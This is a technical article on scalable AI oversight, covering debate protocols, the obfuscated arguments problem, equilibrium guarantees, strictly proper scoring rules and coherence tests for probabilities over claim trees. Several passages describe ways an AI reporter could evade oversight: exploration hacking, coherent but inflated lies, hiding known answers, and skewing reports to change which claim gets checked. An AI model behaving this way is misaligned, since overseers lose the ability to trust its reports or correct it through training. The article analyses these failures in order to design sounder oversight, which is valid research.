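# Eliciting Honest Probabilities over Trees of Subclaims in AI Oversight

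## Claim trees and the probabilities an overseer asks for

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that people cannot check for themselves. Much of today's training pushes a system toward outputs that a person, or a model that imitates one, rates highly. This works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. A reviewer facing a long statistical analysis, or a code change spread over hundreds of files, often cannot, and the system then learns to produce whatever the reviewer approves of. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes one version of the task as finding a training method under which honesty is the model's best policy.

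One family of proposals splits the large claim into smaller ones, and keeps splitting those until each piece is simple enough for a person to judge. The person checks only a few of the pieces. For the rest, the AI states how probable each piece is, and a rule sets its reward by comparing these probabilities with whatever the person did check. The reward is the number that training adjusts the AI to increase. The hope is that under a well-chosen rule, the AI does best by stating its real probabilities, even for the pieces nobody checks.

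### Trees, leaves and aggregators

A claim tree is a main claim split into subclaims, each of which may be split again. Leaf claims, at the bottom of the tree, are those that a human or another trusted source can judge directly. An aggregator is an agreed function that computes a claim's truth value from the truth values of its subclaims. The reporter is the AI that states probabilities. The overseer sets the payment rule, checks some claims and acts on the reports.

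*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines the aggregator as a function that takes a problem, a list of q subproblems and a list of q yes-or-no answers, and must return the right answer to the problem whenever all q answers are right. If even one answer is wrong, the output may or may not be wrong, depending on the function. If the function is "all true", a single false subclaim makes the claim above it false. If it is "most true", as when a modelling assumption counts as justified because most sound papers in the field support it, the output can still be right despite several wrong answers if the majority is large enough. The aggregator may also reject a split that is too hard to verify, and the debater who proposed it then loses immediately.

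The parties fix the aggregator before they start but usually build the tree as they go. If every claim splits into q subclaims, a tree with d levels of splitting has q^d leaves, so ten subclaims and six levels already require a million human judgements. The tree may even be too long for the AI to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short in the form an AI uses can become impractically long in a form that a human can judge.

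A tree with two leaves is enough to show most of what can go wrong with the payments. Suppose an AI has written a change to some payroll software, and let C be the claim that the change is safe to release. Everyone agrees that C is true if and only if two subclaims are both true. A is the claim that the new function returns the right value on every valid input. B is the claim that the library on the production servers behaves as its documentation describes. (The software example in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, ends in a similar place, with a judge looking up which library version runs in production.) The reporter believes that A has probability 0.8. If A is true, it gives B a probability of 0.75; if A is false, 0.5. That fixes a probability for every combination:

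| | B true | B false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

The four inner cells are the joint probabilities, one for each combination of truth values for A and B. The totals at the edges are the marginal probabilities, P(A) = 0.8 and P(B) = 0.7. The conditional probability of B is 0.75 if A is true and 0.5 if A is false. C is true only in the top left cell, so P(C) = 0.6. Multiplying the two marginals would give 0.56, which is too low because A and B tend to be true together under this reporter's probabilities.

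A report is honest if the stated probability equals the reporter's own probability for the claim. The report of 0.6 for C was honest even if the release later breaks the payroll. Checking one subclaim may not settle C. If the overseer checks A and finds it false, C is false. If A turns out to be true, the probability of C rises only from 0.6 to 0.75, because B is still uncertain.

### Recursive debate and the error nobody can find

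The idea of trusting a whole tree after checking one branch goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They proposed a zero-sum debate between two AIs before a human judge, which follows a single path down the tree. One of their examples is counting the primes below a very large number. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which also commits her to a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is too, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and so on until a single number is left, which the judge tests for primality. A range of a million numbers takes about twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues showed that if the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class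 of problems that a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Whether anything like this holds for real debaters depends on what they called their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they left to experiment.

Bob has the hard role in this game because he has to know which half is wrong. The theorem assumes he can find out, but Li and colleagues point out that locating the flawed subproblem may take far more computation than creating the subproblems did.

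In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this gap caused trouble in practice. They ran debates on physics questions with people as debaters and judges, and changed the rules each time the dishonest side found a trick. There was one trick they could not fix, which they named the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into subclaims so that both debaters know it contains an error but neither can efficiently find it, and the judge can hardly tell it from an honest argument.

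The standard illustration uses a number x that is the product of two large random primes. Both debaters can quickly establish that x is composite with the Miller–Rabin test, but the test does not produce a factor, and no known method finds one in a reasonable time. Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the square root of x, into q intervals and makes q subclaims, each stating that one interval contains no factor. If all q subclaims were true, x would be prime. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but Bob would have to factor x to identify the false one in every round, so he guesses. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves into an interval that contains no factor, everything Alice says from then on is true, and the judge at the bottom of the tree rules for her.

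Barnes and Christiano used a two-interval version and did not think this case would defeat a debate. An honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is notoriously hard, so a failure to produce a factor proves little. They worried about how easily the same structure appears where nothing gives it away. Their formal recipe works for any false claim F. Alice picks a proposition G that is as likely to be true as false, and argues "G" and "if G, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of those two statements is false, and which one depends on whether G is true. She can split each statement again in a similar way, using a new proposition that is equally likely to be true or false, and each round leaves exactly one false statement. After ten rounds, one of the 1,024 leaves is false.

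For the physics questions, Barnes and Christiano could build false arguments along these lines that they could not tell apart from honest ones. The honest arguments were also unwieldy. Two honest trees had around thirty nodes each with less than half the tree written out, and the widest disagreement at the leaves was between a claim of about 100 percent and one of 96 percent. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much. This evidence comes from worked examples, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could spot the flaws. Still, the number-theory case shows that the difficulty exists in principle, and the recipe shows that it can arise without any special subject matter.

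A rule that makes Bob lose unless he can point to the error penalizes him for not knowing something that nobody knows. But he can still give probabilities. If there are ten intervals, sized so that the factor is equally likely to lie in any of them, then each subclaim is true with probability 0.9. Alice can't estimate these probabilities any better, so she can't show that any of them is wrong. Later protocols therefore have the AI state probabilities and don't require it to locate the mistake. The most developed of these is prover-estimator debate, in which one AI splits the claim into subclaims and the other estimates their probabilities.

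Ten separate probabilities, however, omit how the subclaims depend on one another. If an overseer multiplies ten probabilities of 0.9 as if the subclaims were independent, the product is about 0.35, which would make the primality of x a real possibility. Bob's actual probability that all ten are true is zero, because he knows they cannot all hold together. That knowledge is part of his joint distribution, so an overseer who collects only marginals doesn't learn it. Barnes and Christiano encountered the two-claim version of this problem and had debaters state each answer conditional on the earlier ones. All of these probabilities are useful only if the payment rule gives Bob a reason to state them honestly. The usual tool is a strictly proper scoring rule, a payment whose expected value is highest only when Bob reports honestly.

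### What an equilibrium promises

A single reporter's best report is the one with the highest expected payment. When there are two AIs, each one's best move can depend on what the other does, so the guarantees for debate protocols describe equilibria. Three concepts recur, and they differ in strength.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Row wins a coin from Column if the pennies match and loses one if they differ. If Row always shows heads, Column should always show tails, after which Row should switch to tails, and so on without end. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, showing heads half the time. Against an opponent who does this, every strategy does equally well on average, so neither player has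 a reason to change.

A dominant strategy is best whatever the other players do. Matching pennies has none, but there is one in a small game that Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses. Row picks U or D, Column picks L or R, and each cell lists Row's payoff and then Column's:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

U is dominant for Row, since it earns 1 rather than 0 if Column plays L and 3 rather than 2 if Column plays R. Column can work this out and plays L. The game's only Nash equilibrium is therefore (U, L), where each player gets 1.

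Suppose instead that Row moves first and commits to D, in a way that Column can see and Row cannot take back. Column then does better with R, and Row collects 2. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy chosen in anticipation of the other's best reply. The commitment has to bind. If Row merely announced D, it would still gain by switching to U, and Column, expecting this, would play L. Row can do better still by committing to play D with probability 0.51 and U with probability 0.49. R is still Column's better reply, and Row earns 2.49 on average.

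Debate is normally a zero-sum game, so committing to a strategy first gives no advantage. Conitzer notes that in two-player zero-sum games, the best randomized strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The important distinction for debate is between dominance and weaker guarantees. If honesty is dominant, an honest debater can play the same way against any opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker result for prover-estimator debate, that the estimator has a good reply to any strategy the prover commits to. Their method can construct that reply only once the prover's strategy is fixed. Li and colleagues, whose own protocol makes honesty dominant, say that dominant strategies are also much easier to reach by training. That is plausible, since a dominant strategy stays the same when the opponent's strategy changes, but a proof of dominance does not show that training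 will reach it more easily.

An equilibrium result establishes that no player can gain by deviating alone from the given strategies, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach them. AI systems learn their strategies by gradient descent, making many small adjustments toward higher reward. This can fail even in matching pennies, where each player's improvement gives the other a new reason to change strategy. According to *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), policies in zero-sum games can circle the equilibrium indefinitely, even in very simple games, although the average of all the policies played does converge. A developer who deploys the latest model instead of the average can't rely on that convergence. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) also reports that gradient methods can almost surely miss some Nash equilibria,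 or settle at points that are not equilibria.

Algorithms designed to find equilibria do better, and *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) lists several that provably converge in zero-sum games. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) reports that no known computationally efficient learning process reaches a Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game. It also proves that no such process with certain properties can exist unless some complexity classes are equal that most researchers believe are distinct.

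Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2018. They knew of no theory explaining why self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, should converge to optimal play, and they described how debate training could cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. The record of self-play in Go and chess is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that self-play will converge in debate.

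Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, separate the claim that a debater at equilibrium is nearly always right from the claim that training has reached an equilibrium. The second claim requires that models of a realistic size can play the equilibrium well, that training has settled, and that it has settled close to a global equilibrium and not just a local one. Diminishing returns from further training are evidence that it has settled, but the evidence about where it settled is much weaker. The failure they consider most likely is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. They know of no robust way to rule it out. A single reporter rewarded by a fixed rule has no opponent to adapt to, so its training avoids the cycles that can arise between debaters, but exploration hacking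 is still possible.

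## Scoring rules that reward an honest probability

In the payroll example, the reporter assigns a probability of 0.7 to B, the claim that the library on the production servers behaves as documented. Suppose the overseer asks for that probability, later inspects the servers, and rewards the reporter based on the report and the finding. Under the obvious scheme, a linear score, a reporter that reports r scores r if B is true and 1 − r if B is false. Reporting 0.7 then scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting 1 scores 0.7. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of methods for eliciting beliefs, points out that this rule pushes the reporter to claim certainty in whichever answer it finds more likely.

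A strictly proper scoring rule removes that temptation. Let x be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false, and let S(r, x) be the score for reporting probability r. A reporter with belief p expects a score of p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0). The rule is strictly proper if, for every p from 0 to 1, this expected score is highest only at r = p. If other reports can tie with the honest one but never beat it, the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

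### The Brier and log scores

The best-known example is the Brier score, from 1950. In its yes-or-no form it pays S(r, x) = 1 − (r − x)², so a report of 0.7 earns 0.91 if the claim is true and 0.51 if it is false. The expected score is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²].

Its derivative with respect to r is 2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r, which simplifies to 2(p − r). This is positive while r is below p, zero at r = p and negative above it, so the expected score climbs to the honest report and falls afterwards. The honest report earns 1 − p + p² on average, and any other report earns (p − r)² less. That squared gap is the misreporting cost. (Some versions add the squared errors for "true" and "false" together, which doubles the cost.)

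The log score pays ln r if the claim is true and ln(1 − r) if it is false. The derivative of its expected value is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), or (p − r)/[r(1 − r)], which has the same sign as p − r, so reporting r = p is again uniquely best. Reporting r instead of p lowers the expected score by p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)], the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A reporter who gives a true claim probability 0 earns minus infinity, so experimenters have to cap the loss, and Schlag and colleagues note that the truncated rule is no longer strictly proper.

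### Where strictly proper scores come from

McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 described the whole family to which these two scores belong, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005) gave a rigorous general version in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. For a yes-or-no claim the recipe starts with any strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning one whose graph bends upward everywhere. With G′ for its slope, the payments are

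S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

Every such rule is strictly proper, and apart from technical conditions on infinite payments, every strictly proper rule has this form.

To see why, average the two payments with weights p and 1 − p. The result is G(r) + G′(r)(p − r), which is the height at p of the straight line that touches G at r. By choosing a report, the reporter chooses a tangent line. Each tangent to a strictly convex function lies below it except at the point of contact, so the tangent that is highest at p is the one that touches there, and an honest reporter expects exactly G(p). The misreporting cost is the vertical gap between G and the chosen tangent,

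D(p, r) = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r),

known as the Bregman divergence of G. The Brier score comes from G(p) = 1 − p + p², and the log score from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

### Small lies are cheap

For the reporter who believes B with probability 0.7, the numbers are:

| Report | Expected Brier score | Brier cost | Expected log score | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7900 | 0 | −0.611 | 0 |
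| 0.75 | 0.7875 | 0.0025 | −0.617 | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 0.7500 | 0.0400 | −0.765 | 0.154 |

Reporting 0.75 when you believe 0.7 lowers your expected Brier payment by a quarter of one percent of the maximum. Reporting 0.9, an exaggeration four times as large, multiplies the expected loss by 16 under the Brier score and by 24 under the log score. For a report r close to the true belief p, the expected loss under a smooth score is roughly ½G″(p)(p − r)², where G″ measures how sharply G bends. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) derives the same quadratic pattern for a family of scores intended for uses such as AI oversight.

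A side benefit that grows in proportion to the lie will therefore outweigh the lost score as long as the lie is small. If the reporter also received a bonus of 0.1 × r, its best report under the Brier score would be p + 0.05. The overseer can shrink this distortion by scaling up the score. If the score were multiplied by ten, the same bonus would move the report by only 0.005.

The formulas above imply that S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) = G′(r), so if every payment lies between 0 and 1, the slope of G can rise by at most 2 in total, from −1 to 1. The Brier score spreads that rise evenly over all beliefs, so any other score with payments in this range that penalizes small lies more at some beliefs must penalize them less at others. Schlag and colleagues prove a version of this result. The log score avoids the trade-off only because its payments are unbounded below, and its penalties for small lies are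 largest near 0 and 1. A reporter who believes 0.96 and states 0.99 loses 0.0009 in expectation under the Brier score and 0.026 under the log score. In Barnes and Christiano's honest physics trees, the widest disagreement at a leaf was about as large as the gap between those two probabilities.

### What the derivation assumes

The calculation assumes that the reporter wants only to maximize the expected score. Attitudes to risk can make that assumption false. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) describe an analyst who thinks a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and is graded by a Brier score with a maximum of 100. The honest report scores 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, for an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 scores 75 either way, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain 75. Schlag and colleagues cite two experiments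 in which people's reports fit this kind of hedging.

An overseer who knows the reporter's utility function can adjust the payments to cancel out its effect. Otherwise, the overseer can use the score to set the probability of winning a fixed prize, because any expected-utility maximizer who wants the prize will try to maximize the chance of winning it. Deterministic payments can't do as well, since Liu and Saona show that the ones that work for every degree of risk aversion in their model reveal little more than which answer the reporter thinks is more likely.

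Training that maximizes an AI's average score fits the risk-neutral assumption, but developers can break that assumption by transforming the score first. Suppose they convert each Brier score into a pass if it exceeds 0.9 and a fail otherwise. Any report from 0.69 to 1 then passes exactly when the claim is true, so an AI that gives the claim a probability of 0.7 has no reason to report 0.7 rather than 1.

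The reporter may also have goals that the score doesn't cover, such as winning a prize for being the best forecaster (see "Contests between forecasters") or getting the release to go ahead. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent that earns one reward for accuracy and another for the approval its report wins (see "Reports that also win approval").

Someone also has to check whether the claim is true, and the probability that they check must not depend on the answer. Suppose a payroll run fails exactly when B is false, and the overseer inspects the library after every failed run but after only a tenth of the successful ones. The reporter earns a Brier score if the overseer inspects and nothing otherwise. If the reporter believes B with probability 0.7, it expects B to be true and inspected with probability 0.07, and false and inspected with probability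 0.3. Its best report is therefore 0.07/0.37, or about 0.19, instead of 0.7. "Paying for a whole tree of reports" covers the case where the overseer checks only some claims. If nobody can ever check a claim, the overseer can only compare reports with one another, as discussed in "Subclaims that no one can settle".

Even if every claim is checked, the report can change the result. Suppose the engineers replace the library with a version they know to be good whenever the reported probability is below 0.7. An honest report of 0.7 leaves the old library in place and scores 0.79 on average. A report of 0.69 triggers the replacement, which makes B true, and the reporter scores 0.90. "Conditional forecasts when reports decide which branch is checked" covers a related problem in claim trees, where the report influences which question the overseer settles.

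Finally, the derivation needs a belief p for the report to match. Economists who elicit probabilities assume, as Schlag and colleagues put it, that beliefs are probabilities or can usefully take that form. A language model might give B a probability of 0.7, then answer 0.5 when a user asks whether the library departs from its documentation. Those answers imply probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 for B, and it is unclear which an honest report should equal. "Coherence between a claim and its subclaims" examines such conflicts. "What language models do under these incentives" covers models trained on proper scores, and "When the reported probabilities can be trusted" discusses whether their numbers express stable beliefs.

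### Honest, accurate and calibrated reports

An honest report can still be far from the truth. In forecasting, "calibrated" usually means that reports match long-run frequencies, so about 70 percent of the claims that a calibrated reporter puts at 0.7 are true. Lovén and Tarkoma use "calibrated" for what this section calls honest, and they warn that the two meanings are not equivalent when a reporter is strategic.

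Suppose that 700 of 1,000 leaf claims are true, and a reporter states 0.7 for every one. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the overseer find the 300 false claims. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about weather forecasts based only on the historical record for a given date, which are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, their term for how concentrated a forecast is. The reporter might even know which 300 claims are false and be hiding it. A calibration check would not expose this, but hiding the answers would lower the reporter's average Brier score from 1 to 0.79.

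An honest reporter can also be badly informed. A reporter that has studied the documentation for the wrong version of the library might honestly give 20 claims a probability of 0.95 each when only 12 are true. Its reports are poorly calibrated and average a Brier score of only 0.64, whereas a report of 0.6 on each claim would have averaged 0.76. Strict properness cannot correct this error, because the reporter expects 0.95 to score highest.

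Rewarding calibration directly can make forecasters less honest. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that the calibration measures used before theirs could reward lying. In one example, the measure is expected calibration error, which groups identical reports, compares each group's report with the share of its claims that are true, and averages the gaps. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If a forecaster always says 0.5, the error shrinks toward zero as the number of claims grows. An honest forecaster almost never gives the same number twice, so each group contains one claim and its share of true claims is either 0 or 1, which makes the error at least 1/3.

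Squared error doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't measure calibration, since it can stay large even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Hartline and colleagues' alternative splits the reports into two groups at a threshold, squares the difference between the sum of the reports and the number of true claims in each group, and averages over all thresholds. Honest reports minimize its expected value, and with enough claims it also separates calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones.

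### Paying the reporter to find out

A reporter can be honest without investigating. Under a proper score, the expected gain from investigating is the average of G at the beliefs the reporter might hold afterwards, minus G at its current belief. This gain is never negative because G is convex, and under the Brier score it equals the variance of the later belief. Logging in to the server would settle B and raise the expected score from 0.79 to 1, a gain of 0.21. Reading the library's change log might move the belief from 0.7 to 0.65 or 0.75 with equal chance, a gain of only 0.0025. If the effort of reading it outweighs that gain, the reporter's best policy is to report its honest 0.7 without reading the log.

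In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) worked out which proper score with payments between 0 and 1 makes this gain largest. The best G is V-shaped, with its point at the reporter's starting belief, so it bends only where new evidence will first move the belief. If the report is above 0.7, one such rule for B pays 1 if B is true and 0 if it is false. If the report is below 0.7, the rule pays about 0.57 if B is true and 1 if it is false. Under this rule, reading the change log is worth 0.036, about 14 times its value under the Brier score, and logging in is worth 0.3 instead of 0.21.

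The V-shaped rule gets this extra effort by giving up precision. A reporter who believes 0.75 can say 0.99 without lowering their expected score, because every report above 0.7 gets the same score. Li, Hartline and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper score makes the rule strictly proper again. But a small admixture penalizes exaggeration only slightly. An overseer who needs the reporter's exact probability, for example to combine it with those of other subclaims, would have to mix in more and give up some of the incentive to investigate.

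The rule also requires the overseer to know the reporter's starting belief. If the ideal rule would produce a gain of c, the Brier score may produce only c², which is far smaller when c is small. But no single score chosen without knowing the starting belief can guarantee more than 32 times what the Brier score guarantees. The Brier score is therefore a reasonable default for an overseer who faces thousands of unfamiliar leaf claims and will rarely know the starting belief for each.

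## Coherence between a claim and its subclaims

A Brier score can reward honest reports on A, B and C one at a time, but the three payroll claims are logically related. C, the claim that the change is safe to release, is true exactly when A and B are both true. If a reporter puts A at 0.8, B at 0.7 and C at 0.9, the overseer can tell that these probabilities are inconsistent without inspecting any servers, because C can't be more probable than B.

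Coherence generalizes this test. A possible world is a pattern of truth values that the claims could have together. The payroll claims have four possible worlds: A and B both true, only A true, only B true, and neither true. A set of reports is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible worlds produces every report in the set.

The probability that A and B are both true, P(C), must lie between 0.5 and 0.7 if P(A) = 0.8 and P(B) = 0.7. This is because the probability that only A is true is 0.8 − P(C), the probability that only B is true is 0.7 − P(C), and the probability that neither is true is P(C) − 0.5, and none of these can be negative. P(C) is 0.7 if B is never true without A, and 0.5 if A and B are never both false. The reporter's value of 0.6 depends on how A and B are related, which the two marginals don't determine.

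Under an "all true" aggregator, the main claim can be at most as probable as its least probable subclaim. Its lowest coherent probability is 1 minus the sum of the subclaims' probabilities of being false, or zero if that sum exceeds 1. Other aggregators have other bounds. If three subclaims each have a probability of 0.9, the main claim's probability can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 under "all true" and from 0.85 to 1 under "most true".

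### De Finetti's sure-loss argument

The statistician Bruno de Finetti defended coherence with an argument about betting. He treated a reported probability as the price at which the reporter will either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the reports are 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.4 for C, which is true exactly when A and B both are, an opponent can sell the reporter tickets on A and B and buy a ticket on C from it. The reporter pays 1.5 and receives 0.4, so it is down 1.1. If A and B are both true, it collects 2 on its own tickets and owes 1 on the ticket it sold. If just one is true, it collects 1, and if both are false, it collects nothing. The reporter therefore loses 0.1 in three of the four cases and 1.1 in the other. Such a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book, and the opponent can arrange it without knowing anything about payroll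 software.

Reports that put C too high also expose the reporter to a guaranteed loss. If the reporter prices C at 0.75, the opponent sells the reporter a ticket on C at that price and buys one on B for 0.7, so the reporter loses at least 0.05 whatever happens. Coherent prices prevent this because, under the distribution that produces them, each ticket is worth its price on average. Every bundle of tickets therefore breaks even on average and can't lose in every world.

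The argument also covers conditional probabilities, through bets that are void if the condition fails. *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) sets out de Finetti's version. A reporter that gives A a probability of 0.8 and C a probability of 0.6 must give B a probability of 0.75 given A, or an opponent can again build a set of bets on which the reporter always loses.

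Betting is a poor way to elicit probabilities because a reporter that expects its opponent to buy tickets does better to quote a price above its real probability. De Finetti's second criterion, based on Brier penalties, leads to the same set of coherent reports. As Schervish and colleagues note, he recognized in 1981 that only this second criterion also gives the reporter a reason to be honest.

### Dominance under a proper score

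In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) considered any continuous, strictly proper score that the overseer adds up over the claims. They proved that for any incoherent set of reports, there is a coherent set that does strictly better in every possible world. They also proved that any alternative to a coherent set does worse than it in at least one world.

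The reports (0.8, 0.7, 0.4) for A, B and C show how this works. The Brier penalty for each claim is the squared error, which is the amount the Brier score takes off 1. The coherent rival is (0.767, 0.667, 0.433), and the total penalties are:

| World | Penalty for (0.8, 0.7, 0.4) | Penalty for (0.767, 0.667, 0.433) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B true | 0.490 | 0.487 |
| Only A true | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| Only B true | 0.890 | 0.887 |
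| Neither true | 1.290 | 1.220 |

The rival set of reports can be found geometrically. Plot each set of reports as a point in a cube, with one axis per claim. The four possible worlds are the corners (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and the coherent reports fill the four-sided solid between them, which takes up a sixth of the cube. The point (0.8, 0.7, 0.4) lies just outside one face of this solid, and the nearest point on that face is (0.767, 0.667, 0.433). Moving from a point outside a convex solid to the nearest point in it reduces the distance to every point in the solid, including all four corners. The Brier penalty is the squared distance to the corner for the actual world, so the move lowers the penalty in every case. For other proper scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with the Bregman divergence that corresponds to the score.

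The guaranteed reduction in penalty is at least the squared distance between the reports and the coherent solid, here about 0.0033. Because the distance is squared, mild incoherence adds very little to the penalty, as do small lies.

Repairing the incoherence does not make the reports honest either. Suppose the reporter's real probabilities are the ones from the payroll table, so the honest reports are (0.8, 0.7, 0.6). The reporter then expects a penalty of 0.65 from the incoherent set, 0.64 from the coherent rival and 0.61 from the honest reports. The repair removes only a quarter of the gap between the incoherent and honest reports, and it moves A and B away from their honest values. It never increases the penalty, whichever claims turn out true, but switching to the honest reports can. If A and B both turn out false, the honest reports incur a penalty of 1.49, more than the incoherent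 ones.

Later proofs dropped some of the assumptions. Pruss and Nielsen extended the theorem to continuous scores that are not sums over separate claims, as Pruss (2021) recounts in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*. Their extension applies to a reporter that assigns a probability to every event definable from the possible worlds, whereas the 2007 theorem covers any finite list of claims. Pruss then replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that no weaker condition suffices. For scores that are always finite, the condition allows the score to jump as long as the jump leaves no gap along the outer edge of the set of attainable scores. If there were a gap, an incoherent report could score inside it, and no coherent report would beat that report in every world.

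Schervish and colleagues let each report have its own proper score, so the result still holds when an overseer weights some leaves more than others. They also cover forecasts of quantities and, under extra conditions, infinite lists of forecasts.

All of these results compare total scores, so they apply only to claims that the overseer scores. If the overseer doesn't score C, a report of 0.4 for C carries no penalty, because any two probabilities for A and B are coherent on their own.

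### Consistent lies and inconsistent honesty

A reporter that wants the release to go ahead can state 0.99 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.97 for C. These reports are coherent. To produce them, the reporter only has to choose a probability distribution more optimistic than its real one and take every answer from it.

An honest reporter can also fail the test. It might estimate A from unit tests, B from the library's bug reports and C from its experience with similar releases, and never notice that the three probabilities are inconsistent. People often make this kind of mistake. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked for the probability that three independent events would all occur. Fewer than half of the respondents consistently gave an answer no higher than the probability of the least likely event, and as a group they greatly overestimated the probability of all three occurring.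 Fischhoff attributed this to a misunderstanding of how conjunctions work.

Incoherence shows that at least one report needs another look, but it doesn't show which one or whether the reporter was lying. It is still a useful warning. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier language models and found that persistent incoherence was a sign of error relative to the truth.

An overseer might also penalize the reporter for incoherence, for example in proportion to its estimates' distance from the coherent set. This would give the reporter a reason to notice the conflict and work out which estimate was wrong, but it could equally well lead the reporter to hide the conflict. A reporter whose honest estimates for A, B and C are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 can escape the penalty by raising C or by lowering A or B, whichever is most convenient. If the overseer often checks A and B but never C, the reporter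 will change C. If the reporter also gains from approval, it will raise C to 0.7 rather than 0.5, and its estimates will still pass any coherence test.

In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) provide some evidence that training for coherence can help. They studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about images by giving a probability for each option. When they merged two options into "A or B", the smallest model gave the merged option 11.5 percentage points less, on average, than it gave the two options separately. Training on regrouped versions of each question cut the typical mismatch from 14.8 points to 5.8 without reducing accuracy. But the correct answers made up 30 percent of the training target, so the experiment doesn't show what a penalty for incoherence would do when nobody knows the answer. Such a penalty would also make agreement among a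 model's answers weaker evidence that they are right, because the model would have been trained to make them agree. An overseer who wants to keep using inconsistency as a warning sign would have to hold some of the consistency tests out of training.

Coherence helps most when something else already keeps the leaf reports honest. If checks hold the reporter to 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, it can't claim more than 0.7 for C. How much this limits a lie depends on how certain the subclaims are. Ten subclaims at 0.99 confine the main claim to between 0.90 and 0.99, but ten at 0.9 allow anything from 0 to 0.9. For the tree with a million leaves, even a probability of 0.999999 for every leaf is compatible with a main claim that is certainly false. (Prover-estimator debate adds a consistency check between rounds, described in its own section.)

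### Why full coherence is out of reach

Coherence is easy to check when each claim appears only once in the tree and only the aggregators link the claims. The overseer can test each split separately. If every claim's probability is consistent with those of its immediate subclaims, a single distribution exists for the whole tree, because the distributions for neighbouring splits share only one claim and agree on its probability.

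In practice, subclaims in different branches are related. Suppose A depends on the production server running version 2 of the library, B depends on it running version 3, and the reporter gives each version a probability of 0.5. Reports of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.5 for C pass the test at every split. But the server can't run both versions, so A and B can't both be true, and the only coherent probability for C is 0. To catch this, the overseer has to notice a conflict between two claims that may be thousands of nodes apart.

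A complete check must consider all the claims together, and n claims can have up to 2ⁿ possible worlds. Ten claims have at most 1,024, but sixty can have more than a billion billion. An overseer can often avoid listing them all, but no known method is fast for every set of claims. If a reporter gives every claim probability 1, its reports are coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together. Deciding this for arbitrary logical claims is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every instance. For smaller sets of claims, an overseer can use linear programming. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses it to compute the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against language models' forecasts about stock returns. The models became more incoherent as the logical links between events grew richer.

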